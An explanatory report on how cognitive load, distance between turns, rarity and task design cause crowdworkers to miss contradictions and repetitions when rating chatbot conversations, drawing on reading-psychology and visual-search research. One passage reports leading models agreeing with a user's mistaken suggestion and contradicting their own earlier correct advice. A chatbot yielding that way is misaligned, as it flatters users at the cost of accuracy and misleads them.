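# Cognitive load and missed inconsistencies in crowdsourced ratings of chatbot conversations

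## What raters are asked to judge and what counts as a missed inconsistency

Developers and researchers often pay people, called raters, to read a chatbot's conversations and judge how good it is. Raters recruited through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk are called crowdworkers. Raters miss some faults, especially contradictions between statements that are far apart. The usual explanation is cognitive load, the demand a task makes on working memory, where people hold the small amount of information they are thinking about. Few studies have measured this load in raters directly, so the explanation is often an interpretation.

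### How an evaluation runs

An evaluator collects conversations by having either people or a second language model chat with each chatbot. Using a language model is cheaper. Raters who took no part in the conversations then read them and answer questions, and the evaluator averages the answers into a score for each chatbot. For example, ABC-Eval, which Sarah Finch and colleagues published in 2023, covered 100 conversations between people and each of four chatbots, according to *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025).

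Raters answer three kinds of question. For a Likert rating, they score a whole conversation or one turn (one message by one speaker) on a short numbered scale, usually 1 to 5. For a comparison, they pick the better of two conversations, sometimes with a tie allowed. For a behaviour label, they answer yes or no to whether one named fault or feature is present in each chatbot turn. ABC-Eval used all three kinds on the same conversations, with 16 behaviour labels. Some studies mix the kinds. In MEDAL, Mendonça and colleagues had raters answer yes or no for eight faults, once per conversation instead of once per turn, and then give an overall score from 1 to 5.

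Each kind of answer is turned into a score differently, and the same set of choices can be reported in more than one way. In *Recursive Self-Improvement for Long-Horizon Role-Playing Dialogue*, Li and Wu (2026) collected 600 blind choices between an old and a new version of a role-playing system. The new version won 294, lost 119 and tied 187. Its win rate was 49% over all judgments, or 71% excluding ties.

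For studying missed faults, the main difference between scores and behaviour labels is that only a label records where the rater saw something wrong. A score of 3 might mean that the rater noticed a contradiction, or that the chatbot was dull. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) give a good example in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, although a language model did the judging. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on transcripts of real meetings and debates and had it continue such conversations. Its continuations averaged 5.3 on a 10-point consistency scale and the human originals averaged 5.2, but labels for each turn showed that the model repeated itself far more than the people had.

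Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, warned that asking about too many qualities at once raises raters' cognitive load and makes judging harder. This was the opinion of specialists at a workshop, not a measured result. They also complained that evaluators have no common vocabulary, since different teams have asked about much the same quality under the names fluency, readability and grammaticality.

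### The faults

A self-contradiction is a chatbot turn that contradicts something the chatbot said earlier. In one exchange that Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) reproduce in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, a chatbot describes itself as a stay-at-home mom and, when the user asks how many kids it has, replies that it has none yet. For a conversation with turns *u*₀, *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ, they define the task as deciding whether the last turn, *u*ₙ, contradicts any earlier turn. A full answer also names the earlier turns that it contradicts. The later turn is therefore the one at fault, but a rater who has forgotten the earlier turn can't recognize the contradiction.

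A partner contradiction occurs when the chatbot contradicts something the user said, such as asking how the user's sister likes living in Madrid after the user said she lives in Lyon. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a less clear case, in which a user mentions owning a cat and, more than 40 turns later, asks for flowers for the home. A chatbot that suggests lilies, which are poisonous to cats, does not directly contradict what the user said, so whether a rater should flag the turn depends on how the evaluator worded the label.

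Repetition means restating something unnecessarily. In the example from Kamoi and colleagues, one speaker promises to bring the documents and another asks whether that speaker will bring them. This definition relies heavily on the rater's judgment, since a recap that the user requested is not a fault. In MEDAL, the raters were graduates in linguistics and related fields, not crowdworkers. They agreed on more than 95% of cases for factual errors but only about three quarters for repetition.

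It is also not always clear what counts as a contradiction. A chatbot may change its position openly and give a reason, and most people would not call that a fault. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations with deliberate flaws, counts unacknowledged changes as contradictions. A later turn should match earlier claims in scope, strength and qualifiers, or acknowledge what changed. By this standard, "usually safe" becoming "safe" twenty turns later is a contradiction, and it is easy to miss. Chatbots also contradict themselves by agreeing with users. In a test conversation from *MultiChallenge* (2025), the model tells a user that the next step after connecting an e-reader to wifi is to register it. The user later suggests that the only step left is choosing a book, and most of the leading models at the time agreed.

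Any of these types of inconsistency can be local, between neighbouring turns, or global, between turns far apart.

### An example conversation

The conversation below is invented. It has 30 turns; the user writes the odd-numbered ones and the chatbot the even-numbered ones.

| Turns | What happens | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The user wants help with a birthday dinner for eight on Saturday. The chatbot asks what the guests eat. | |
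| 3–4 | The user would like a lemon tart. The chatbot says to bake it on Friday, because it needs a night in the fridge to set. | |
| 5–8 | They choose a starter and some cheeses. In turn 8 the chatbot advises taking the cheese out of the fridge an hour before serving. | |
| 9–12 | They settle on a shoulder of lamb. In turn 12 the chatbot says it needs four hours in the oven. | |
| 13–14 | The user asks about potatoes. The chatbot says they can go in halfway through the lamb's two hours. | Local contradiction: turn 14 against turn 12 |
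| 15–19 | They discuss drinks, music and seating. | |
| 20 | The chatbot advises, unprompted, taking the cheese out an hour before serving. | Repetition of turn 8 |
| 21–25 | They write a shopping list and plan for a guest who will arrive late. | |
| 26 | The chatbot says to bake the tart on Saturday afternoon, because it goes soggy overnight. | Global contradiction: turn 26 against turn 4 |
| 27–30 | They go over the timing of the starter, and the user says thank you. | |

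In both cases, the chatbot contradicts itself. Only one user message separates turns 12 and 14, while 21 turns separate the two pieces of advice about the tart. Turn 26 is reasonable on its own.

A thorough check for self-contradiction would compare each of the 15 chatbot turns with every earlier one, which makes 105 pairs. Checking for partner contradictions adds 120 pairs of a chatbot turn and an earlier user turn. Few paid readers seem likely to work this way, but one of the automatic detectors that Nie and colleagues built does. It pairs the latest turn with each earlier turn by the same speaker and keeps the highest contradiction score.

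### Counting what raters find

Suppose a rater correctly flags turn 14 for a contradiction but also flags turn 18, a false alarm, because a remark about music seems to clash with something. Three of the conversation's 15 chatbot turns are faulty, so the prevalence of faults (the share of turns that have one) is 20%. The rater flagged one of the three faulty turns, so recall (the share of real faults that were flagged) is one in three. One of the rater's two flags was correct, so precision (the share of flagged turns that really have a fault) is one in two. The missed inconsistency is turn 26, which contains a real clash that the rater did not flag.

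One conversation is too few to judge a rater by, so take 1,000 chatbot turns, again invented, of which 50 contain a contradiction.

| | Contradiction present | No contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater flags the turn | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Rater does not flag it | 40 | 948 | 988 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is 5%, recall is 20% (10 of 50), and precision is 83% (10 of 12). An evaluator who used the share of flagged turns as the contradiction rate would report 1.2%, about a quarter of the true rate.

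In a real evaluation, nobody has the column totals. Evaluators usually have agreement instead, meaning how often raters give the same answers. If a second rater finds nine of the same ten contradictions plus one other, and raises the same two false alarms, the two raters differ on two turns in 1,000 and agree 99.8% of the time. Together they have found 11 of the 50 contradictions.

Correcting for chance does not help here. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction:

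κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect if each rater scattered the same number of flags at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With *p*ₒ = 0.998 and *p*ₑ ≈ 0.976, kappa comes to about 0.92, which most evaluators would be delighted to report. Kappa does expose a different problem. Two raters who each flag ten turns, with no turn in common, still agree on 98% of the 1,000, and their kappa is about zero. But if some contradictions are easy and the rest are hard for everybody, raters will find the easy ones together and miss the hard ones together, and no measure of agreement can tell this apart from a conversation with few faults.

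Identifying missed inconsistencies therefore requires a standard other than the raters' own answers, such as faults that the evaluator plants or cases that several people have checked. For their main test set, Nie and colleagues had crowdworkers write contradictions into existing dialogues and kept only those that three other people all recognised. This gives clean labels but discards contradictions that a checker missed, so recall on such a set probably overstates how well raters detect contradictions.

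### Why misses matter more as chatbots improve

Older chatbots often said things that had nothing to do with the conversation, and any attentive reader could spot that from a single turn. A comparison in Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie's *SODA-EVAL* (2024) illustrates the change, though by now it is history. They analysed 100 dialogues by hand from a collection that GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model, had written. They set the results beside ABC-Eval's figures for four chatbots from before 2022. (In a separate experiment in the same paper, raters revised their scores after seeing faults that a machine had listed.)

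| Share of responses with the issue | GPT-3.5 dialogues | Chatbots from before 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 47% |
| Coherence | 14% | 15% |
| Common sense | 12% | 28% |
| Repetition | 8% | 7% |
| Relevance | 0% | 48% |

Relevance problems disappeared and coherence problems, which include contradictions, hardly changed in frequency, but the share of coherence problems among responses with any issue rose from roughly 28% to 48%. The comparison is rough because GPT-3.5 wrote both sides of each dialogue in one go, while the older chatbots talked with people. The categories also differ, since ignoring earlier information counted as a coherence issue for GPT-3.5 but as a relevance issue for the older chatbots. Still, the change fits the expectation of Mehri and colleagues that evaluation would move from fluency towards long-term coherence and common sense.

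There seems to be no good published rate of how often current chatbots contradict themselves in long, ordinary chats with users, and the nearest measurements all concern something slightly different. Kamoi and colleagues had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 continue real meetings and debates for 30 turns, with the model playing every speaker. Under plain instructions, contradictions and similar faults were nearly absent from GPT-4.1's continuations, particularly when it wrote all 30 turns at once. But the rater was a language model, and its counts of contradictions had almost no correlation with people's (0.04). In the human check, five people read 1,080 turns, some by GPT-4.1 and some from the real conversations, and flagged six contradictions each on average. The correlation between their counts was only 0.21. Six may be close to the true number, or each reader may have missed most of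 the contradictions.

Other tests find far more problems, partly because they count more kinds of problem. Li and Wu report that 14% of 49,824 replies in 100-round role-playing conversations were bad, or about 14 per conversation. That figure includes contradictions, repetition, formatting defects and other faults, and it comes from a small company's internal test of five unnamed models. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested whether seven 2026 models kept to a user's standing rule while also answering the question at hand. The models did both in 90.9% of cases at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, so performance declined little over that range, but individual models averaged from 62.4% to 100%. Breaking a user's rule is related to partner contradiction, and these results are only weak evidence about self-contradiction. GPT-5.5 met every requirement in only 41.1% of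 responses to Ye and colleagues' Chinese tasks, which ran for 12 to 76 turns and were selected partly for difficulty.

Longer conversations give contradictions more chances to occur. *When Stories Evolve* (2026), which concerns stories rather than dialogues, found that stopping the evaluation at step 10 would have missed 56.1% of the contradictions visible by step 20 in a group of leading models. If contradictions appeared at a steady rate, it would have missed 50%, so most of the 56.1% comes from reading only half the steps.

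If contradictions are becoming rare, the precision of the rater in the table of counts will fall even if the rater's skill stays the same. Suppose the same person rates 1,000 turns from a better chatbot, with five contradictions instead of 50. At the same recall and false-alarm rate, the rater finds one contradiction, misses four and flags about two sound turns, so precision drops from 83% to about a third.

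## Why a reader under load misses a contradiction

In the birthday-dinner conversation, the chatbot says in turn 4 to bake the tart on Friday and in turn 26 to bake it on Saturday. To flag turn 26, a rater has to:

1. understand turn 4 and store it;
2. still have it in mind at turn 26, or bring it back;
3. compare the two turns;
4. decide that the clash is a fault, and not a change of plan or a loose phrase;
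5. report it.

A failure at any of these steps leaves the same trace in the data, a turn without a flag.

Cognitive load seems to interfere most when the reader compares the two contradictory turns, after recalling the earlier one. Working memory holds so little that even a relaxed reader has lost turn 4 from it long before turn 26, and has to retrieve it from long-term memory. The usual explanation, that load fills working memory and pushes out the early turns, is therefore probably wrong about where the problem occurs.

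### Storing the earlier turn and bringing it back

Load seems to do little harm at the first step, taking in the text. In two experiments reported in *Minding the load or loading the mind* (de Bruïne, Jolles and van den Broek, 2021), people read six-sentence stories, some of them while remembering six digits or letters. In the first experiment, readers answered 85% of simple yes-or-no questions about the stories correctly with the memory task and 88% without it. The gap was wider in the second experiment, at 84% against 92%, but even the loaded readers had clearly taken in the stories. A rater can therefore pass a comprehension check and still be too loaded to notice contradictions. Haste presumably does more harm at this step, since a rater who skims turn 4 has nothing from it to recall later.

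Readers usually recall an earlier statement without deciding to look for it. In the RI-Val model of reading, which *Validation of illustrated texts* (2026) summarises, whatever a person is reading automatically reactivates related material from earlier in the text or from general knowledge. The reader links the new sentence to that material and then checks whether the two fit. *Children's comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative* describes an example from Albrecht and O'Brien (1993) in which people read that Mary is a strict vegetarian and, a few sentences later, that she orders a cheeseburger and fries. Readers typically slow down at such sentences, so the order must have reactivated some memory of Mary being a vegetarian.

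The words "bake" and "tart" in turn 26 should remind the rater of turn 4 in the same way. But by then the rater has also read about lamb, potatoes and cheese, so the memory may come back weakly or not at all. For the contradiction about the lamb, the earlier turn is much easier to recall, because turn 12 is still fresh when the rater reaches turn 14.

Readers seldom go back far in a text, although raters can scroll up. In the eye-tracking data of *What Can Eye Movements Tell Us about Higher Level Comprehension?*, people had trouble with phrases that referred wrongly to something earlier in the text. Most of their backward glances stayed within the same line, and few went more than one or two lines up, which was not far enough to reach the original mention. People whose job is to find contradictions may scroll back more, but they need a reason to, and the obvious one is a mismatch they have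 already half noticed.

### Comparing the two turns

In the first experiment by de Bruïne and colleagues, 41 students read 64 stories, pressing a key for each new sentence. In one story, Mia takes a friend home to play. The second sentence says either that her house has a big garden or that she lives on the sixth floor with no garden. Three sentences about baking cookies follow, and in the last sentence the girls enjoy the cookies in the garden. When the students had nothing to remember, they spent an average of 1.91 seconds on last sentences that fitted the story and 2.25 seconds, or 18% longer, on the same sentences when they contradicted it. When the same students were holding six digits in memory, the difference shrank to 4%, too small to distinguish from chance.

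The second experiment, with 161 people, also varied the distance between the last sentence and the one it clashed with, which came either directly before it or with three sentences in between. One group remembered six letters. Another judged whether each letter rhymed with the Dutch word for "sea", which interrupts the reading but leaves nothing to remember. The table gives the extra time readers spent on the last sentence when it contradicted the story, converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates.

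| Second task | Clashing sentence directly before | Three sentences in between |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 17% |
| Judging rhymes | 25% | 12% |
| Remembering six letters | 10% | 12% |

Without a memory task, readers reacted much more strongly to a contradiction when the two sentences were adjacent, but adjacency didn't help when they had a memory task. The rhyming task interfered less than the memory task when the sentences were adjacent, so the interruptions alone don't explain the result.

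This is good evidence that load interferes with comparing, but it does not show that load is especially bad for distant contradictions. If anything, the second experiment suggests the opposite, because the drop from 17% to 12% at the longer distance was not statistically reliable. The first experiment did find a reliable drop at the same distance. De Bruïne and colleagues suggest that the second experiment was less able to detect a drop because it compared different people instead of the same people with and without load. They also question the common assumption that more distance simply means more load. It is safer for an evaluator to treat distance and load as separate problems, since distance makes the earlier claim harder to recall, while load makes it harder to use.

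Slower reading doesn't show that a reader has found a contradiction, and none of these readers had to report one. In a much older experiment, reported in *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) told 94 psychology students that some texts contained contradictions and asked them to write down the numbers of the contradictory sentences and explain the contradiction. An experimenter first went through a practice text aloud and pointed out its two contradictions. The students could take as long as they liked and had the whole text in front of them. The contradictory sentences were always the last two.

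Some students read a single paragraph, and others read the same paragraph after two introductory ones. The last sentence also varied, presenting the contradictory information either as already established or as new. In a text about voters, for example, the second-to-last sentence was about "erratic changes" in opinion. The last one then referred either to "this stability", as if the reader already knew about it, or to confusion "thus stabilizing political opinions", as a new conclusion. The following recall figures are based on the paper's counts.

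| | Contradiction phrased as established | Contradiction phrased as new |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 89% (42 of 47) | 68% (32 of 47) |
| Three paragraphs | 64% (30 of 47) | 38% (18 of 47) |

Students who were looking for contradictions and had unlimited time still missed most of them in the hardest condition. Distance can't explain why the longer texts were harder, since the contradictory sentences were adjacent in both the short and long texts. Glenberg and colleagues think that readers try to connect each new sentence to something they have already read, and that a longer text offers more places to connect it without revealing the contradiction. Having more sentences to check may also have increased load, but they did not measure it.

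The students' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had noticed a contradiction. In 45 of the 66 misses, the student rated their understanding of the text at 3 or 4 out of 4. Glenberg and colleagues propose that readers assume they have understood until something seems wrong, and a contradiction doesn't seem wrong to readers who never compare the two conflicting statements. Asking raters how sure they are would probably not reveal many of their misses.

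In the example conversation, turn 14 mentions "the lamb's two hours" as if they were already agreed on. Because of the phrasing effect, this should prompt the rater to look for the matching claim in turn 12. But turn 26 presents baking on Saturday as new advice and gives a new reason, that the tart goes soggy overnight. A rater can add both to what they know about the tart without checking them against turn 4.

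Even a rater who makes the comparison may do it roughly. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer two, although they know that it was Noah. According to an article in The Conversation, 80% of participants in the original study of this "Moses illusion" missed the error, despite a warning that something would be wrong with some of the questions. Cantor and Marsh (2017) note in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* that people also accept a reference to the Atlantic as the largest ocean and later show that they know it is the Pacific. The checking process in the RI-Val model works by simple pattern matching, which would explain these errors, since Moses and Noah have enough in common to pass. "Friday" and "Saturday" are also similar, as are "four hours" and "two hours", so a contradiction at turn 14 is easier to miss than its position suggests.

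Contradictions may be harder to notice in text that is easy to read. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, people noticed more of the misleading questions when the print was hard to read, but they also answered fewer of the other questions correctly. Current chatbots write very fluently, which may make their contradictions easier to miss, although a hard-to-read typeface is very different from awkward prose.

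A check for mismatches won't catch the repetition in turn 20, because the advice about the cheese agrees with turn 8. To count it as a flaw, the rater has to remember reading the advice earlier and decide that repeating it was unnecessary.

### Deciding that it is a fault and reporting it

A rater who notices that Friday has become Saturday may still explain the change away. The chatbot might have thought of a better method, or "bake" in turn 26 might mean only a final few minutes in the oven. Readers are good at such repairs, and writers of test material can underestimate this. When 62 students judged the 64 contradictory stories used by de Bruïne and colleagues, a majority found 55 strongly or very strongly inconsistent, but four only weakly so. In one story, Lars and his brothers attend different schools but are later all on "the school's football team". Some readers will take this as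 loose wording rather than a contradiction.

What readers say about a text can also differ from what they register while reading it. In *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information*, people rated true statements as less plausible when they came from a source with little expertise, but they read those statements no more slowly. Explicit judgments draw on considerations that play no part in moment-to-moment reading, so a rater who slowed down at turn 26 might still not flag the contradiction. In a preliminary study by Glenberg and colleagues, however, nearly every reader confidently accepted a passage that contradicted the earlier text, and in interviews afterwards none indicated that they had noticed the contradiction but not reported it.

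Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, separates how well people can tell faulty turns from sound ones (sensitivity, *d′*) from how much evidence they want before flagging one (the criterion, *c*):

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is recall, *F* is the share of sound turns that the rater flags, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve. A criterion of 0 is neutral, and higher values are stricter.

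The invented rater who flagged 10 of 50 contradictions and 2 of 950 sound turns has a sensitivity of about 2.0 and a criterion of about 1.9, which is very strict. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, the rater would find about 42 of the 50 contradictions but would also flag about 150 sound turns. Low recall can therefore come from a strict criterion as well as from poor sensitivity. If load stops raters from comparing turns, it should lower their sensitivity. Making them afraid of false alarms should raise their criterion.

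The longer texts in the experiment by Glenberg and colleagues seem to have lowered students' sensitivity to contradictions. Students caught a much smaller share of them, but did not become more cautious about flagging sentences. In texts without a contradiction, 15% of those who read one paragraph and 19% of those who read three wrongly flagged one of the last two sentences.

### Rare faults and long sessions

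Contradictions are probably rare in conversations with good chatbots, and people often miss rare things. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for an object in a picture. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts an early experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which cutting the share of pictures with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports the same effect outside the laboratory. When 1% of cases had cancer, experts reading mammograms missed cancers that readers found when half of the cases had it.

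*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity hardly changed. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

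Whether this happens to people rating chatbots depends partly on feedback. The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every picture whether they were right. Evaluators can rarely give such feedback, since they don't know the right answers. Without feedback, some experiments found no shift, and when people sorted items one at a time, rarity sometimes led them to start counting milder cases. A rater who has seen no real contradiction for an hour might start flagging turns that are merely vague, which would lower precision instead of recall. Experiments with rare phishing emails, which resemble text rating more closely than pictures do, have had mixed results on whether rarity raises misses.

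Readers may simply stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and in 50% for the others. After one in four displays, the experimenters asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and most of the analyses suggested that mind wandering explained the misses better than rarity did. The title is stronger than the paper's conclusion, which allows that rarity has some direct effect. Because the experimenters couldn't assign people to daydream, a third factor such as tiredness could have caused both the mind wandering and the misses.

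Mind wandering is almost the opposite of overload. A rater with too much to keep track of needs a lighter task, but that may not help a rater whose mind wanders out of boredom.

Evidence about decline over a session transfers less well. In vigilance experiments, people watch for occasional signals and typically get worse at detecting them over time. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those signals are brief, whereas a medical image stays in view until the expert moves on. A transcript also stays in view, so a tired rater can reread it. De Bruïne and colleagues speculate that fatigue affected their readers, because contradictions reliably slowed readers under load in the second experiment, which had half as many stories, but not in the first. An evaluator can easily check for fatigue by giving raters the conversations in random order and comparing how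 many planted faults they find early and late in the session.

### From laboratory tasks to chatbot conversations

The largest distance that de Bruïne and colleagues tested was three short sentences. The two claims about the tart are 21 turns apart, which in a real conversation could mean thousands of words. Their experiments support the general claim that load and distance weaken people's response to contradictions, but don't show how many contradictions a rater will miss across 21 turns. The recall figures from Glenberg and colleagues are more directly relevant, because their readers had the text in view and had to report what they found. But their longest text was three paragraphs by a single author, whereas someone rating a conversation has to remember who said what.

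Visual search is less similar to rating conversations. A letter T is visible in one place, but nothing in turn 26 looks wrong until the reader remembers turn 4. Results about the criterion probably carry over best, since raters also have to decide how much evidence justifies a flag, and results about where people look probably carry over worst.

*Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) reviews failures to notice things in plain view, from typos to pedestrians. In one task it describes, people searched photographs for particular objects, such as one specific shoe, and for whole categories, such as any animal. They missed many more of the category targets, especially when searching for both kinds at once. Raters looking for any contradiction are also searching for a very broad category. If text works the same way, they will miss more contradictions when they are also watching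 for faults that are easier to define.

### Other explanations of a miss

Low effort, which evaluators tend to suspect first, particularly with poorly paid crowdworkers, surely explains some of these errors, but paying people more does not eliminate them. In four experiments with 914 participants, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, found that money reduced the Moses illusion only slightly. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward improved detection of rare targets in visual search, but that prevalence had a stronger effect. Glenberg and colleagues checked whether their students split into a careful group that caught every contradiction and a careless group that caught none. They found that confident misses were spread across students about as chance would predict, although the evidence is limited because each student read only two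 contradictory texts.

Reading times help to identify raters who rush, since someone who gets through 30 turns in 20 seconds has not read them. Long reading times are harder to interpret. In the experiment by de Bruïne and colleagues, holding six digits in memory doubled the time that students spent on the last sentence, but people in the experiment by Dewis and colleagues also took longer over displays without a target when their minds had wandered. A slow rater who misses contradictions may therefore be overloaded or distracted. Randomly varying the pay would test the effort explanation more directly. If a bonus for correct flags restores most of the lost recall, the raters were able to find the contradictions but had not put in the effort.

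Unclear definitions are a better explanation when raters noticed the clash but did not think it counted. Instructions may not specify whether an unannounced change of advice is a contradiction, and machine-written contradictions can be ambiguous. Raters also let a clash pass when they read charitably, assuming that the chatbot meant something sensible. Charitable reading doesn't seem to explain the Moses illusion, though. Speckmann and Unkelbach used multiple-choice questions that always offered the correct answer, so participants had no need to be polite about a faulty question, but the illusion persisted.

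A follow-up question distinguishes both of these from a failure to notice. After the ratings are in, the evaluator shows raters turns 4 and 26 side by side and asks whether they contradict each other. A rater who says yes had missed the contradiction, and one who says no had probably judged it acceptable. Some pairs should be consistent, because raters who see only contradictory pairs will learn to say yes.

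Raters who understand the definition can still disagree about a case. Such a disagreement should be stable, so it helps to give the same rater the same conversation again after a few weeks. If the rater flags turn 26 the second time, the first miss was probably a lapse. A repeated miss is less informative, because the rater may disagree or may have overlooked the contradiction again. In *Errors in visual search*, people missed clearly visible targets more or less at random but tended to miss hard-to-see ones repeatedly, and a contradiction across 21 turns is hard to see.

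None of these checks shows that load caused the remaining misses. A workload questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, on which people score a task's mental demand, time pressure and effort, would at least show whether raters felt under load. But long, confusing conversations could raise both the scores and the number of misses without one causing the other. Varying the distance between the clashing turns tests memory instead. If raters catch fewer contradictions as the distance grows, they are having trouble remembering the earlier claim, which can happen without any extra load.

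The most convincing test of whether load matters would give raters a second task. An evaluator could plant contradictions between nearby turns and between distant ones, have a random half of the raters remember six letters while reading, and show everyone the clashing turns side by side afterwards. If load matters, the raters remembering letters should be less sensitive to contradictions, including those they recognise when shown the turns together. Real rating tasks don't involve memorising letters, so the evaluator would also want to vary the demands of the rating task itself, for instance by asking for one behaviour label or ten.

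In chatbot evaluation, the evidence that load makes raters miss contradictions is still mostly indirect. In *SODA-EVAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie use load to explain what their raters overlooked, and in the pilots for ABC-Eval, raters agreed more when tasks were smaller. Smaller tasks may reduce load, but they are also less tedious and easier to define clearly, so the higher agreement could come from better attention or a clearer question.

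## Deciding how much conversation to show and what to ask

An evaluator can lighten a rater's task by showing less of each conversation or asking fewer questions about it. Asking each rater fewer questions mostly costs money, because somebody else has to answer the rest. Showing less can make inconsistencies impossible to detect. In the birthday conversation, a rater who sees turn 26 without turn 4 reads sensible advice about a lemon tart and can't tell that it contradicts the earlier turn, however carefully they read.

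### A few turns, the whole conversation or a summary

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, tested this choice directly. They used 40 dialogues in which one person recommended films to another, so the "system" that raters judged was a person. The dialogues typically had 10 or 11 turns of about 14 words each, so even a complete one was only about 150 words long.

Raters on Mechanical Turk judged one response from each dialogue. They all saw the user message that the response answered, along with zero, three or seven earlier turns, with seven counting as the full context. In one task, raters judged whether the recommended film was relevant to the user's request, yes or no. In a separate task, raters also saw the user's next message and rated how useful the response was on a three-point scale. Three people answered each question about each response.

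In a second phase, raters saw a short substitute instead of the earlier turns. It was either the user's first request verbatim, a summary by GPT-4 (an OpenAI model from 2023), or GPT-4's brief statement of what the user wanted. Across both phases, 78 experienced workers took part. The table shows their agreement as Cohen's kappa.

| What raters saw of the earlier conversation | Relevance | Usefulness |
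|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three turns | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven turns (full context) | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A GPT-4 summary | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| The user's need, as stated by GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Raters agreed more about relevance as they saw more of the dialogue, but they agreed least about usefulness with the full context, the longest of the three lengths. Siro and colleagues attribute this to conflicting evidence. Sometimes the system recommended a film that had already come up, and the user then said they would watch it. Raters with the whole dialogue could see the repetition and had to decide whether it mattered when the user seemed happy. Some of their disagreement may therefore come from noticing a fault that the other groups could not see. An evaluator who chose the amount of context by agreement alone would show three turns, and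 raters would miss these repetitions.

Raters who saw no earlier turns also gave more favourable ratings on both questions, probably because they had no evidence against the response and assumed it fitted the user's earlier requests. If raters treat contradictions the same way, they will mark a response as sound when an earlier turn is missing, even though they can't tell whether it is. Offering "can't tell from what is shown" as an answer would expose at least some of these cases.

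The amount of context changed the ratings themselves as well as how often raters agreed. Siro and colleagues took the majority answer for each response and compared it across groups. For relevance, the majority answers with no context and with full context matched about 60% of the time, when random answers would match 50% of the time. For usefulness, they matched only about 15% of the time. Random answers on a three-point scale would match about a third of the time, so the extra context must have shifted ratings in a consistent direction. Forty responses is a small sample, but the result is a good reason not to compare two chatbots whose raters saw different amounts of conversation.

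None of these raters looked for contradictions, so the study can't show how many they would have found. It is easy to work out how many they *could* have found, though. A rater finds a contradiction only if the earlier turn is on the screen and the rater then notices the clash:

recall = *v* × *r*

where *v* is the share of faults whose earlier turn is visible, and *r* is the share of those visible faults that raters flag. Showing less of the conversation may raise *r*, since readers in the experiment by Glenberg and colleagues caught more contradictions in one paragraph than in three. But it can lower *v* sharply. In the birthday conversation, a rater who sees each chatbot turn with the seven turns before it can catch turn 14, which contradicts turn 12. The repeated advice about cheese is 12 turns after the original and the new advice about the tart is 22 turns after the old, so neither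 is detectable. With *v* at one third, even a perfect rater finds one fault in three. A rater with the full text does better as soon as *r* exceeds a third.

Showing raters the user's first request produced the highest agreement, and Siro and colleagues recommend it for getting reliable labels without making people read the entire dialogue. They explain that it worked because users in these film dialogues tended to keep one preference throughout, so the first request contained most of what a rater needed to judge a recommendation. Still, raters who saw it gave the same relevance verdict as those with full context for only about 70% of responses. The first request would be nearly useless for finding self-contradictions because it doesn't include the chatbot's earlier claims. In the birthday conversation, for example, the rater would learn from it only that there will be eight guests on Saturday.

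A summary contains the earlier claim only if the summariser happened to keep it. For example, "They planned a lemon tart, to be made ahead" is a fair summary of turn 4, but it omits the word "Friday". Siro and colleagues accepted a summary if it named at least two thirds of the films in the dialogue, and had to regenerate 15 that fell short. That standard is reasonable for judging recommendations, but a summary that met it could still omit a film that the system later contradicted itself about. They also found that GPT-4 sometimes got the order of the dialogue wrong, which matters for contradictions because the later turn is the one at fault. Newer models presumably write more accurate summaries, but they still have to leave things out, and nobody can tell in advance which detail a chatbot will contradict.

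### The user's next message

Evaluators also have to decide whether raters should see how the user reacted. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) describes a second experiment, in which 84 Mechanical Turk workers rated 100 responses from the same collection of film dialogues on a 100-point scale. One group saw only the user's request and the response, while the other also saw the user's next message.

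When raters could see the user's next message, the median usefulness rating fell from 70 to 56, often because the user turned out to have seen the film or to dislike something about it. These lower ratings were probably more accurate, since they correlated better with two experts' ratings of user satisfaction (0.66, compared with 0.55 without the message). But agreement about relevance fell from a kappa of 0.70 to 0.57. Some raters gave an irrelevant recommendation a high score because the user had accepted it, while others marked down a relevant one because the user didn't like it.

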